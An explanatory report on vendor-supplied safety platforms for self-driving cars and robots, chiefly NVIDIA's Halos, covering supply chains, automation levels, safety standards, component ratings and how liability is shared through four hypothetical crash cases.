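# Vendor-supplied safety platforms for autonomous vehicles and robots: what they cover and who is liable

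## Suppliers, developers, operators and the basic rules of liability

A vendor-supplied safety platform is a package of computers, operating software, monitoring functions, test tools and inspection services that one company sells to others as a base for building self-driving vehicles or robots. The best-documented example is Halos, from the American chip company NVIDIA. On its product page *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions*, NVIDIA promises buyers shorter development and easier integration. But the arrangement also means that several companies help make one machine. When that machine injures someone, it may be hard to establish whose work failed, and harder to settle who should pay.

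In this report, the platform supplier sells the platform, the developer builds a finished vehicle, driving system or robot on it, and the operator runs the finished machine. One company can hold more than one role. For example, a firm that develops its own robotaxis and runs the taxi service is both developer and operator.

### The supply chain

Carmakers bought parts from outside firms long before automated driving, and automation has added to the parts they buy. Wyatt (2019), a partner at the law firm Skadden, wrote in *Manufacturers Won't Bear All Liability For Driverless Vehicles* that the necessary parts include processors, cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), communications, maps, and the software that uses all of these to drive the vehicle. Wyatt thought it nearly certain that carmakers would not design or make every part themselves.

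The robotaxi that Uber plans to offer in the San Francisco Bay Area involves at least four companies. Lucid, Nuro and Uber set out their roles in a July 2025 announcement, which Lucid's law firm, O'Melveny (2025), reprinted. Lucid builds the car, an electric SUV called the Gravity, and fits the self-driving hardware on its own assembly line. Nuro supplies the self-driving software, which goes into the car only when Uber puts the car into service. Nuro also leads the work on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the finished system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Uber or its fleet partners own and operate the cars. Nuro's system runs on a DRIVE AGX Thor computer from the fourth company, NVIDIA, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. In November 2026, Kothari reported in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A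 Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* that the companies had begun tests with no human supervisor on board and expected to sell rides from the first quarter of 2027.

A robot's supply chain also starts with component makers, who sell motors, sensors and computers to a robot manufacturer, but it differs further down. In a factory, a firm called an integrator often fits the robot with tools, sensors and fencing for one job at one site. The operator is usually the employer of the people who work near the machine. Singh (2026), in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, observes that operators configure how robots work, choose their surroundings and set the maintenance schedule. A sound robot can therefore become dangerous because of where it is used.

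### Three ways of buying

A developer can buy only parts, such as a computer, and do the rest itself. It can buy a platform, which includes computers, operating software, monitoring and usually a matching set of sensors, and add its own driving software. Or it can buy a complete driving system, in which case the supplier also writes the software that decides where the car goes.

NVIDIA sells in all three ways. NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* lists Zeekr, a Chinese car brand, as a buyer of the company's Thor computer. Wayve is preparing a robotaxi with Nissan and Uber that runs Wayve's own driving software on Hyperion, NVIDIA's reference design for computers and sensors. The Mercedes-Benz S-Class robotaxi uses NVIDIA's driving software as well as its hardware. The article also says that every major commercial robotaxi programme runs on NVIDIA technology, but that count includes companies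 that may use only NVIDIA's data-centre machines. Tesla, for example, is included because it trains its driving models on NVIDIA supercomputers. Knowing that a vehicle "runs on NVIDIA" therefore gives an injured person very little information about who made the component that failed.

Deals also change from one kind to another. In September 2026, Lucid and the ride-hailing company Bolt announced a fleet of at least 25,000 cars for Europe. They named Hyperion as the base and left open who would write the driving software. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) points out that Hyperion is not a self-driving system on its own. A month after the announcement, Bolt chose NVIDIA's driving software, the Alpamayo Stack, which turned a platform purchase into the purchase of a complete system. The companies' roles still overlap, because Bolt and NVIDIA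 will tune the software for European roads together.

Uber has more than one arrangement for buying self-driving technology. In a 2026 press release, NVIDIA announced that Uber would launch a fleet running entirely on NVIDIA's driving software in 28 cities by 2028, starting with Los Angeles and the Bay Area in the first half of 2027. If Uber's Nuro and NVIDIA launches both keep to schedule, a passenger in San Francisco could ride on the same day in one car that runs Nuro's driving software on an NVIDIA computer and another that runs only NVIDIA's software. In the second car, NVIDIA is both the platform supplier and the developer of the driving system.

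### Levels of automation

The usual terms for who does the driving come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineers' association. It sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5 by what the system does and what remains for a human. Levels 2 to 4 matter most here.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human driver watches the road throughout and corrects the system's mistakes. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under stated conditions, and the human may stop supervising but must take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe stop without human help if something fails or the car is about to leave the stated conditions. Level 5 is the same without the limits on conditions. SAE International gives the example of a faulty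 brake that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. In a Level 2 car the driver notices and steers back, while a Level 4 system corrects the steering itself and keeps the car moving until it can stop safely. A robotaxi that carries passengers with nobody ready to take over is a Level 4 vehicle.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within stated conditions, so the term covers Level 3 and above but not Level 2. These conditions are called the system's operational design domain and consist of the roads, speeds, weather and places its makers designed it for. One example in the SAE document is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at 25 miles per hour or less. The manufacturer of a driving feature chooses both its level and its operational design domain.

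The SAE document also states that its division of roles is technical, not legal, a caution that people tend to skip. "Level 4" means that no human has to watch the road, but it does not mean that the maker of the driving system has to pay for a crash. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm's advisory of May 2026, lists the carmaker, the provider of the driving system and the remote operator as the parties possibly at fault at Level 4. At Level 3, the human is also on the list, since the system may ask for help too late or the human may fail to respond.

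### Two ways for a machine to be unsafe

A self-driving car can hurt someone because part of it broke, or even when every part works as intended. Engineers treat these as separate problems, under separate standards, and much of what a platform supplier can promise depends on the distinction.

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A malfunction may be a random hardware failure, such as a memory chip that corrupts a number, or a systematic failure, such as a programming error that recurs under the same conditions. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that the function itself is safe when it works properly.

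The international standards body ISO (2022) has a second standard, ISO 21448, for the safety of the intended functionality. This means freedom from unacceptable risk when nothing has malfunctioned but the system's design or perception falls short. For example, a car might fail to brake because its camera software mistakes a pale lorry for bright sky, even though the hardware works and the code meets its specification. ISO notes that such shortfalls matter especially where a function relies on machine learning. A separate standard covers attacks by hackers.

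### The basic rules of liability

Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. A person injured by a machine can usually base a claim on either negligence or product liability.

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The injured person must prove four things: that the other party owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused the injury, and that there was a loss. If a taxi company skips a brake service and one of its cars then fails to stop and injures a cyclist, the cyclist has a clear negligence claim.

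Strict product liability looks at the product instead of the maker's conduct. The injured person need not prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. One sensor leaves the factory with a cracked solder joint; the rest of the batch is fine.
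- A design defect is present in every copy. All cars of one model carry software that cannot predict that a child may run after a ball.
- A warning defect lies in what the maker failed to tell people. The maker knows that the system cannot cope with heavy rain, and the manual does not mention rain.

The word "strict" somewhat overstates the rule. Wyatt points out that in many American states a manufacturer generally escapes liability if it took reasonable care and the product met the state of the art. Wyatt's firm defends manufacturers, but the point matters in design cases, where the main dispute is often what a better design would have looked like. Software may also count as a product. Greenberg Traurig reports that courts increasingly treat the driving system as one, just as they do brakes or airbags.

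Contractual obligations differ because they come from a promise and generally bind only those who made it. If a supplier promises computers that work at 60°C and delivers computers that fail at 40°C, the developer can sue for breach of contract. Because a pedestrian is not a party to that contract, they cannot sue under it, and a clause in it does not normally take away their own claim.

Often more than one party is at fault. In an early American case, *Lommatzsch v. Tesla*, the driver of a Tesla that had hit stopped cars sued Tesla and, as Wyatt recounts, the service centre that had replaced one of the car's sensors. Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties. If a speeding van and a lorry with bad brakes together cause $100,000 of harm, and a court puts 30% of the fault on the van's owner and 70% on the lorry's, the victim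 may collect all $100,000 from the van's owner. Not every legal system applies this rule in every case, and some American states would limit the van owner's liability to $30,000.

A party that has paid damages can then seek recourse, which is a claim against another party that shares responsibility. The van's owner, having paid $100,000, can demand $70,000 from the lorry's owner. If the lorry's owner is bankrupt, the van's owner bears the $70,000 loss and the victim still keeps the full $100,000. Victims favour joint and several liability mainly for this protection, which is also what well-funded defendants most complain about.

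### Four separate questions

The question "who is responsible?" for a self-driving car can mean any of four things, and the responsible company may not be the same for each. The same is true of an ordinary car, for example when a carmaker fits brake hoses from an outside firm, the hoses crack in cold weather, and a driver breaks a leg.

1. Who must make the machine safe? This duty exists before any accident, and it comes mostly from vehicle regulation and workplace law. Here the carmaker must sell a car whose brakes work, whoever made the hoses.
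2. Who must report the problem and recall the product? These are duties to a public authority, and a recall can fall due before anyone has been hurt. They do not settle who pays. The American road-safety regulator requires crash reports and investigates incidents, but, as Greenberg Traurig notes, it leaves fault to the courts and the states.
3. Who pays the injured person? The driver may sue the carmaker, the hose firm or both, and will probably prefer whichever is easier to find and able to pay.
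4. Who bears the cost in the end? If the carmaker pays the driver and then recovers the money from the hose firm, the loss has moved. It may move again, to the hose firm's insurer. Recourse decides some of this. So do contracts, above all through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims.

Public statements about self-driving cars tend to answer only one of these four questions but sound as if they answer all of them. Wyatt mentions several companies, including Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Google, that said years ago they would accept liability for crashes of their self-driving cars. That answers the third question, but a carmaker could still pay the victim and then make a claim against the company that supplied the computer.

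### The four test cases

In this hypothetical accident, a Level 4 robotaxi with nobody at the wheel hits a pedestrian who is crossing the road lawfully. Her damages come to $10 million. The developer built the vehicle, wrote its driving software and bought the underlying safety platform from a supplier (the second way of buying). A separate operator runs the taxi service and has maintained the car as instructed. The car was inside its operational design domain. These facts stay the same while the cause of the accident changes.

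Case A is a failure of functional safety. A fault in the platform's computer corrupts the pedestrian's position, and the car drives on as though she were further away. The platform includes monitors that should detect faults of this sort and stop the car, but they miss this one.

In case B, the developer's driving model predicts that the pedestrian will wait at the kerb, and proposes a path across the crossing. The supplier's guardrail, which is software that checks and can override what a learned driving or perception model proposes, approves the path. Nothing has broken, so the shortfall is in the safety of the intended functionality.

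In case C, the developer runs the platform outside the conditions in its safety manual. The developer must meet these conditions, called assumptions of use, for the platform's safety claims to hold. They differ from the operational design domain, which describes the roads and weather the whole car is designed for. The manual gives a maximum temperature for the computer, but the developer has mounted it in a compartment that gets hotter. The computer slows down in the heat, and the brake command arrives too late.

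In case D, the platform works correctly on delivery and for a year afterwards. The supplier then issues a software update, which the developer installs across the fleet. A programming error in the update delays some of the sensor data, so the car responds to where the pedestrian was a moment earlier.

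## What a full-stack safety platform contains

Engineers call the layers of hardware and software in a machine its stack, because each layer depends on the one beneath it. A driving program needs an operating system, which in turn needs a computer. A full-stack safety platform is a set of products from one supplier that addresses safety at every level of the stack. A buyer should find at least four things in it:

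- a computer that detects its own faults
- an operating system that stops a failure in one program from spreading to others
- software that checks what the driving or robot program proposes to do
- tools and services that help to show that the finished machine is safe

"Full" refers to how many layers the platform includes. The supplier may have done only part of the safety work in each layer, and the customer need not buy every layer. When NVIDIA launched Halos for vehicles in March 2025, Riccardo Mariani, its vice president of industry safety, described it as a set of elements from which partners could choose what they needed for their own products.

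### The vehicle version: hardware and operating software

Halos for vehicles starts with DRIVE AGX, NVIDIA's family of in-car computers. Hyperion, the reference design, adds the sensors. Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at NVIDIA, told the trade newsletter DVN that Hyperion defines the type, number and placement of sensors a car needs for a given use. Its recommended sensors are ones that NVIDIA and its customers have already worked with.

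The current version, Hyperion 10, comes with two sensor sets. Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, described them in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). The basic set has ten cameras and three radars, and suits a car whose driver still supervises. The Level 4 set has 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars, and the car also needs a backup computer. Wu said the extra hardware lets the car stop safely after any single failure, such as the loss of GPS, as Level 4 requires.

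Halos OS runs on this hardware. NVIDIA divides it into four parts, of which three are in the car.

Halos Core is the operating system itself. It includes a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several separate virtual ones, so a crash in one should not affect the software that controls the car. NVIDIA rates Halos Core at ASIL D, the highest of the four grades in ISO 26262 for how reliably a car's safety functions must work.

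Halos SDK sits above it and connects the driving software to the sensors and the rest of the vehicle. Cameras, radars and lidars send data in different formats and at different rates, and the SDK gives the driving software one standard interface to them all. A developer can then swap a camera without rewriting the driving program. Switching to a cheaper camera can still cost more overall because, as Herrtwich points out, a new sensor also requires new driving data and a retrained model.

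Halos Applications contains rule-based safety functions. Some, such as automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring, are common in ordinary cars, while others are guardrails for AI driving models. The fourth part, Halos Infra, runs in data centres, where developers train and test their software.

If the supplier in the four test cases sold a platform like Halos, the computer fault in case A would be in the bottom layers, and the guardrail that approves a dangerous path in case B would be part of Halos Applications.

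### How the classical software checks the driving model

An end-to-end driving model is a single model that turns sensor data into a trajectory (a planned path with timing), without separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. NVIDIA publishes a family of such models, called Alpamayo, along with training data, so that developers can adapt them. It also refines the models into its own finished driving software, DRIVE AV.

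NVIDIA's executives disagree on whether to call these models black boxes. Wu told The Verge that the model is a black box and that NVIDIA does not know exactly what it is doing. Herrtwich, speaking to DVN, rejected the term because NVIDIA selects the training data carefully and can trace it. Both can be right, since a company may know everything that went into a model and still be unable to explain why it produced a particular path.

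NVIDIA therefore runs a second, older kind of driving software alongside the model. This "classical" stack has separate components for perception, prediction and planning, and engineers can verify each one against established safety standards. The check works as follows:

1. The model and the classical stack both process the sensor data, and the model proposes a trajectory.
2. The classical stack forms its own picture of the road and works out what it would do.
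3. It then tests the model's trajectory against that picture. Herrtwich notes that the classical stack would never have come up with some of these paths, but it can still judge whether they are safe to drive.
4. If the path passes, the car follows it. If not, the car uses a fallback plan. In a diagram that NVIDIA (2025) published, these are the only two kinds of plan that can reach the car's controls.
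5. The comparison repeats at every frame, that is, with each new set of sensor readings. It takes place inside the car and does not depend on an internet connection.

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane. The classical stack might wait behind it, while the model proposes edging round it across the centre line. The classical stack then checks whether an oncoming car could reach the gap before the vehicle clears it, and allows or rejects the manoeuvre.

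NVIDIA lets the model drive and uses the older classical stack to block the model's driving decisions when necessary. Herrtwich explains that the classical stack always drives correctly but not always comfortably. The model drives more smoothly and more like a human.

Herrtwich assumed that the filter rejects perhaps 2% of the model's proposals, and expected the share to fall to 0.2% within a few versions. A low rejection rate is good only if the filter is catching the dangerous paths, and the rate does not count the ones it misses, as in case B. Wu said that the model responds within 100 milliseconds, whereas a classical stack usually takes several hundred. Checking one finished path may well be quicker than planning one from scratch, but a late rejection is of little use, so a developer should ask how long the check takes.

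Soares writes in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the Mercedes-Benz robotaxi will run both stacks in parallel on Hyperion and that Uber will offer the rides. Wu compared NVIDIA's role in such projects to that of a "tier one" supplier, a firm that sells complete systems directly to carmakers. Engineers from both companies adapt the software to the car. In Munich, by contrast, Uber is launching robotaxis with Autobrains, which supplies its own driving AI and uses only the Hyperion platform from NVIDIA.

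### Halos SAFE: evidence from simulation

The vehicle version also includes an evaluation tool, which NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls Halos SAFE. This appears to be the new name for a method that Topan, Anand and colleagues described in detail in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. The method produces evidence for a safety case, mostly by simulation, because road testing alone would take too long.

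For example, one of the document's sample requirements, for an advanced Level 2 car, allows no more than one serious conflict at unprotected intersections per 20,000 hours of driving. If the true rate is exactly one per 20,000 hours, the chance of driving *n* hours without a conflict is about e^(−n/20,000). To be 95% confident that the car does better than this, the tester needs enough conflict-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%. That takes 20,000 × ln 20, or about 60,000 hours, which is three times the 20,000 hours in the requirement.

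The target for fatal crashes is far stricter, at no more than one in every 10 million to 100 million hours. Showing that cars meet even the 10-million-hour target would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need about 34 years, and would have to start again whenever a software change made the old results unreliable.

Topan and colleagues address this problem in several steps. The developer first collects real driving data that matches how customers will use the car, since motorway driving is little evidence of how it handles junctions. Software then picks out the relevant scenes, in this case the junctions. A simulator rebuilds each scene from the recording and can vary it, for example by making a crossing car arrive a second later. The driving software is tested in the rebuilt scenes, an analysis program looks for collisions,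 and people review whatever the program flags.

Some safety claims need simpler tests than others. Engineers can test whether a car brakes for obstacles that do not exist by replaying recorded sensor data and watching for false alarms. Testing how a car handles an intersection requires simulating other road users who react to it, which takes far more resources.

The simulator may be wrong. One way to check it is to simulate a real drive, with the same vehicle and software versions, and compare the result with what happened on the road. Good averages can also mislead. Topan and colleagues cite safety engineer Philip Koopman's example of a system that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests, so that group would bear most of the harm while everyone else became safer.

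NVIDIA intends to sell only some of the components this method requires, such as the scene-rebuilding software NuRec, and expects partners to supply others. The developer still has to set requirements for its own vehicle and produce results that meet them. Halos SAFE is therefore an example of a layer that the supplier covers only in part.

### The robot version

Factories have mostly kept people safe from robots by fencing the robot in, or by stopping or slowing it when someone comes near. Neither method suits a humanoid that works among people. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the robot maker Agility, rejects making the robot too weak to hurt anyone, because it could not do useful work either (quoted in 杨, *英伟达发布Halos软件，加速人形机器人商业化安全认证*). The robot must instead recognise what it may touch and how hard it may push.

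NVIDIA announced Halos for robots on 22 June 2026, with Agility as its first user (NVIDIA, 2026). Agility's humanoid, Digit, works in warehouses and factories for customers including Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm. Agility is building NVIDIA's robot computer and operating system into its own system for detecting people, but the software that does the detecting remains Agility's.

NVIDIA's robot computer, IGX Thor, runs AI on its main processors and safety functions on a small separate processor called the Functional Safety Island. The island has its own power, clock and connections, so a fault in the main processors should not disable it. NVIDIA describes it as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four grades for industrial safety systems.

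Holoscan Sensor Bridge carries data between the computer and the robot's sensors and motors. It encrypts the data and uses a safety protocol along the whole route, because damaged camera data can make the robot act unsafely even when the computer works perfectly.

Halos Core comes in two configurations for robots. The simpler one uses Linux, a general-purpose operating system, and small real-time systems on the safety processors. The other adds QNX, a BlackBerry operating system long used in safety-critical machines, and a hypervisor that keeps QNX and Linux in separate compartments. Linux then runs the AI while QNX runs the critical functions. In both configurations, a software package collects hardware error reports and passes them to the safety island and to a safety chip from another manufacturer.

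Much of this was unfinished at launch. Both configurations of Halos Core were in early access, so registered developers could try them before general release. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* still lists the software as early access, although the same page advertises a "production-ready software stack". NVIDIA also offered robotics middleware, which links a robot's programs together, and the Halos Infra development tools, but not yet for safety applications. In June 2026 the German testing company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting IGX Thor, Halos OS and the Sensor Bridge to see whether they were ready for certification.

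### A forklift in a trailer

The Outside-In Safety Blueprint is sample software that uses cameras in the building to help control a robot. NVIDIA calls the robot's own sensing "inside-out" safety and the building's cameras "outside-in". The best-documented example is an autonomous forklift loading a lorry trailer.

The forklift has an onboard safety system that slows or stops it near obstacles. Inside a cramped trailer, the sensors can mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. The blueprint temporarily switches off, or "mutes", the onboard system while the cameras show that nobody is nearby. This example is unusually demanding because a mistake by the added software can remove a protection the forklift already had.

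AI software tracks people and forklifts in the camera images. It reports when either crosses a virtual tripwire at the trailer entrance, and when a person enters or leaves a restricted area around the loading zone. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* treats this software as a separate component that the integrator must install first. NVIDIA offers a version, but the blueprint only receives the results.

**Unfamiliar input.** A monitor checks whether the images still resemble those the AI can handle, because a failed light, steam on a lens or a blocked camera can make the AI unreliable. In NVIDIA's launch article, the monitor responds by raising an alert, and the forklift's own safety system comes back on. In NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, however, the decision software discards readings from a camera that the monitor has marked unhealthy, and loss of all the sensors forces the safe state. An integrator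 should therefore test what happens when the only camera with a view of the worker fails while the others keep working.

**Event fusion.** Another program combines reports from several cameras and passes on only the high-confidence ones. It throws away late reports, since an old report that the area is clear could be worse than none.

**The decision.** The last program keeps track of three things: whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in the restricted area. It mutes the onboard safety system only if the forklift is inside, the number of people is zero and the restricted area is empty. In every other situation the onboard system stays on. One loading job might go like this:

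| What happens | Forklift in trailer? | People in trailer | Person in restricted area? | Onboard safety system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift approaches | No | 0 | No | On |
| Forklift drives in | Yes | 0 | No | Muted |
| Worker enters the loading area | Yes | 0 | Yes | On |
| Worker walks into the trailer | Yes | 1 | No | On |
| Worker leaves the trailer and the area | Yes | 0 | No | Muted |

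The program counts people by adding one at each entry and subtracting one at each exit. If the cameras miss an exit, the forklift works slowly for no reason, but if they miss an entry, the count stays at zero with someone inside. The restricted-area warning protects that worker until they walk out of the area and into the trailer. The warning then clears, all three conditions for muting hold, and the program mutes the onboard system with the worker inside.

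Faults in the safety software lead to a stricter response. In NVIDIA's example programs, a lost connection or an overdue decision locks the system in the safe state. Even if the connection recovers, the program keeps sending the command to turn the onboard safety system back on until an outside controller requests a release and every fault has cleared. The connection signal comes every two seconds, so a program that allows three missed signals takes about six seconds to declare a failure, and a forklift can travel a long way in that time. The integrator chooses how many missed signals to allow.

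The integrator also writes the decision rule for its own site, according to NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)*. The forklift rule is a narrow worked example. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* says that with two forklifts in the area, the software may not be able to identify which one a command is for. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describes version 1.3 as still an early-access release and warns against using some of its features in production. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the forklift example as a safety concept, a much earlier stage than a finished installation.

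### What other suppliers sell

Other companies divide the work differently. Mobileye, an Israeli company best known for driver-assistance chips, sells them together with its own perception software. It also sells Mobileye Drive, a complete self-driving system for robotaxis. A carmaker such as Volkswagen provides the vehicle, and an operator runs the taxi service. Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride computers can run a customer's own driving software. In 2025 Qualcomm also introduced a finished driver-assistance system, developed with BMW, which other carmakers can buy. The human driver still has to supervise that system.

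Wayve, a British company, sells the driving model and leaves the car, sensors and computer to others, as in the Nissan robotaxi described earlier. QNX supplies an operating system and a hypervisor, but no software that recognises pedestrians or plans a path.

By the four-part definition, Wayve and QNX each sell only part of the stack. Mobileye and Qualcomm come much closer to selling all of it, since their products range from the chip to the driving software. Halos stands out because NVIDIA sells so much of the stack separately and also offers inspection of the customer's integration. Platforms also contain one another's products. If a robot maker buys Halos Core with QNX, one supplier bills it for an operating system that contains the work of at least two companies, which may matter a lot if the separation between the compartments fails.

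The table shows the usual division for a developer that buys Halos as a platform and writes its own driving or robot software.

| Layer | What the supplier provides | What remains with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | DRIVE AGX or IGX Thor, with built-in fault detection | Mounting, cooling and power; a safe response to reported faults |
| Sensors | The Hyperion sensor design for cars; Holoscan Sensor Bridge for robots | Choosing and fitting the sensors; new data and training if they change |
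| Operating system | Halos Core, sometimes with QNX inside | Correct set-up; every program that runs on it |
| Run-time checks | Guardrails and emergency braking for cars; the Outside-In example software for robots | Fitting the checks to the machine; for Outside-In, the decision rule for each site |
| Driving or robot behaviour | Optional for cars: Alpamayo models or the finished DRIVE AV software | All of it, unless the developer buys DRIVE AV |
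| Evaluation | The Halos SAFE method and some of its tools | Safety requirements, test results and the safety case |
| Inspection | A check by NVIDIA's lab that the Halos parts are correctly integrated | Final certification of the whole machine by an outside body |
| Finished machine | Nothing | Brakes, steering or limbs; the operational design domain; instructions for the operator |

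## What a platform can and cannot guarantee

A platform supplier finishes its computer and operating software before it knows which vehicles will use them. It cannot know how hot the computer's compartment will get or how quickly the brakes will respond, yet the safety of its product depends on both. The supplier therefore documents its assumptions about these conditions, and its safety claims apply only if those assumptions are true.

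### Safety elements out of context

ISO 26262 has a name for a part that a supplier develops in this way: a safety element out of context. The part can be a whole system, a piece of hardware or a program, and ISO (2018) gives an example of each in its guidelines to the standard. A supplier can sell the same part for many products, but only "when the validity of its assumptions can be established during integration", in the standard's words as *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) quotes them. The work has five steps:

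1. The supplier imagines a typical vehicle, what could go wrong in it, and how strict the safety requirements on the part would then be.
2. It designs and tests the part against those requirements.
3. It writes a safety manual, which states the assumptions and tells the developer how to install, configure and test the part.
4. The developer analyses the hazards of its real vehicle and checks each assumption against it.
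5. If an assumption does not hold, the developer carries out an impact analysis to find out which safety claims the mismatch affects. It may then have to change the vehicle, add a protection of its own or ask the supplier for a different part.

Besides temperature and voltage, the assumptions include timing limits and the safety mechanisms that the supplier expects to find elsewhere in the vehicle, according to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek.

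Suppose a supplier assumes that a car can tolerate a computer fault for 300 milliseconds before anyone is in danger. Its platform detects faults within 100 milliseconds, which leaves 200 for the car to respond. A developer then fits the platform to a heavy van that needs 350 milliseconds to respond. The platform still works as specified, but the van takes up to 450 milliseconds to detect the fault and respond. At 50 km/h, it can travel about two metres further than the supplier allowed for.

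Some conditions are very specific. Rockwell Automation's *SIL Requirements*, part of the instructions for an industrial safety controller, forbids installers to put modules that draw more than 6.2 watts next to the controller when the controller runs above 55°C in a SIL 2 application. The developer in case C broke a similar condition by mounting the computer in a hot compartment. The supplier's evidence therefore no longer applied, although the computer may still have been safe at that temperature.

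The developer is responsible for checking the assumptions. The chipmaker Microchip requires integrators to fulfil every assumption of use in its safety manual, and its *Abbreviations and Definitions* also makes them responsible for verifying those assumptions. For a full platform, this means reading several manuals. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025), which lists what NVIDIA's inspection lab may inspect, names separate NVIDIA safety manuals for the chip, the operating system and a mathematics library. Outsiders may be unable to read such documents. For example, NVIDIA releases its application note on the safe use of its robot computer only under a confidentiality agreement.

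The details of the rules may soon change. ISO (2026) put a new draft of the guidelines to a ballot in October 2026, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the full revision would not appear until 2027.

### "SIL 3 capable" and SIL 3

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to a safety function, such as "stop the robot arm when a person comes within a metre", rather than to a chip. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, from the industrial controls maker Omron, explains that a "SIL 3" component can support functions up to SIL 3 but is not enough on its own to achieve one. Omron's *Suppliers Are Quoting That Their Products Conform To IEC 61508* states flatly that a buyer cannot comply with IEC 61508, the industrial functional safety standard, just by choosing parts with the right label.

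The finished function has to pass three tests, which the engineering company ABB lists in its guide to the method:

- The combined rate of dangerous hardware failures must be low enough.
- The design must meet limits on its architecture, for example on how many faults it must survive.
- Every part must have sufficient systematic capability, which measures confidence that its makers kept design and programming errors out.

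Even a part's systematic capability holds only if the user follows its safety manual, according to the IEC 61508 definition quoted in SILMETRIC's *Systematic Capability for Elements* (2014).

Rockwell Automation's rule for its own controllers is that everything in a SIL 3 function, from the sensor to the actuator (the part that moves something, such as a motor or a brake), must be SIL 3. The Functional Safety Island in NVIDIA's robot platform is SIL 3 capable, but the safety protocol that NVIDIA supplies for carrying sensor data to the computer is rated SIL 2. A stop function that relies on one camera and that one link therefore does not reach SIL 3, even if a SIL 3 processor makes the final decision. The developer may be able to reach SIL 3 by combining two independent channels of a lower grade, and NVIDIA designed parts of the chip for such pairing, but the developer must then show that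 the channels are independent.

One product can also have two grades. In its June 2026 safety brief for IGX, NVIDIA rates the chip's development process at up to ASIL D, but the chip's protection against random hardware failures at only ASIL B. The corresponding industrial grades are SIL 3 and SIL 2, with SIL 3 for the safety island alone. The older Orin car chip has the same split, according to NVIDIA's autonomous vehicle safety report. A developer who reads "ASIL D" in a brochure should therefore check what the grade applies to.

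The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, separates software that performs a specific safety function from "silent" software, which performs none. An operating system may be very good at keeping its programs out of each other's memory, but it does not detect pedestrians.

### Adding up the failures

The ASIL grades include numerical targets for random hardware failures. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the ASIL D target as 10 dangerous failures per billion hours, and the ASIL B and C target as 100. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) uses the same ASIL D figure.

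Suppose a developer applies the ASIL D target to a complete emergency braking function. The function needs the platform, the sensors and the actuators, and a dangerous failure in any of them can stop the car from braking. The suppliers quote these invented figures, in dangerous failures per billion hours:

- platform: 6
- sensors: 3
- actuators: 4

Each part's failure rate is well below 10. But a failure in any one of them can disable the braking, so the rates add up to 13 and the function misses its target. No supplier misled anyone, but each compared its own part's rate with the target for the whole function.

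The difference matters more in a large fleet. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis, each driving 5,000 hours a year, covers 50 million hours. It would have a dangerous failure about every two years at the target rate, and about every 18 months at 13 failures per billion hours. Even a function that meets ASIL D will sometimes fail, so the fault in case A could occur in a computer that met every numerical target in its specification.

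One way to meet the budget is to add a second computer that takes over when the first fails. Some events, such as a flooded compartment, will still disable both. If one dangerous failure in ten disables both, the computers contribute about 0.6 instead of 6, and the total falls to 7.6. This works only if the second computer takes over in time.

The supplier's figure of 6 also depends on the developer, because it includes only failures that the platform does not detect and control. The computer might have 60 potentially dangerous failures per billion hours, detect 54 of them, and report those so that the car can stop safely. If the developer's software ignores the reports, all 60 count, and the function misses its target by a wide margin.

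According to the chipmaker Infineon, adding failure rates is one of two methods that ISO 26262 offers. Neither method deals with driving mistakes. A failure rate measures how often hardware breaks, so accidents like the one in case B don't increase it.

### When nothing has failed

When a person pushes a bicycle across a dark road, far from any crossing, the vehicle's sensors detect something, but the software has to classify it and predict its path. The person moves like a pedestrian and partly looks like a cyclist, so a model trained mostly on people at crossings may get the classification or the path wrong.

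Under ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, the developer has to identify in advance the conditions that could trigger a wrong response and estimate how dangerous the result would be. The developer then either improves the system or narrows its operational design domain, for example by excluding unlit roads. Next, the developer tests the known dangerous situations and searches for unknown ones. This search is never complete, so the developer also needs a criterion for when the remaining risk is acceptable. NVIDIA describes the aim as a vehicle that "rarely fails to detect a pedestrian in its path". ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver sleeping while a Level 2 system steers.

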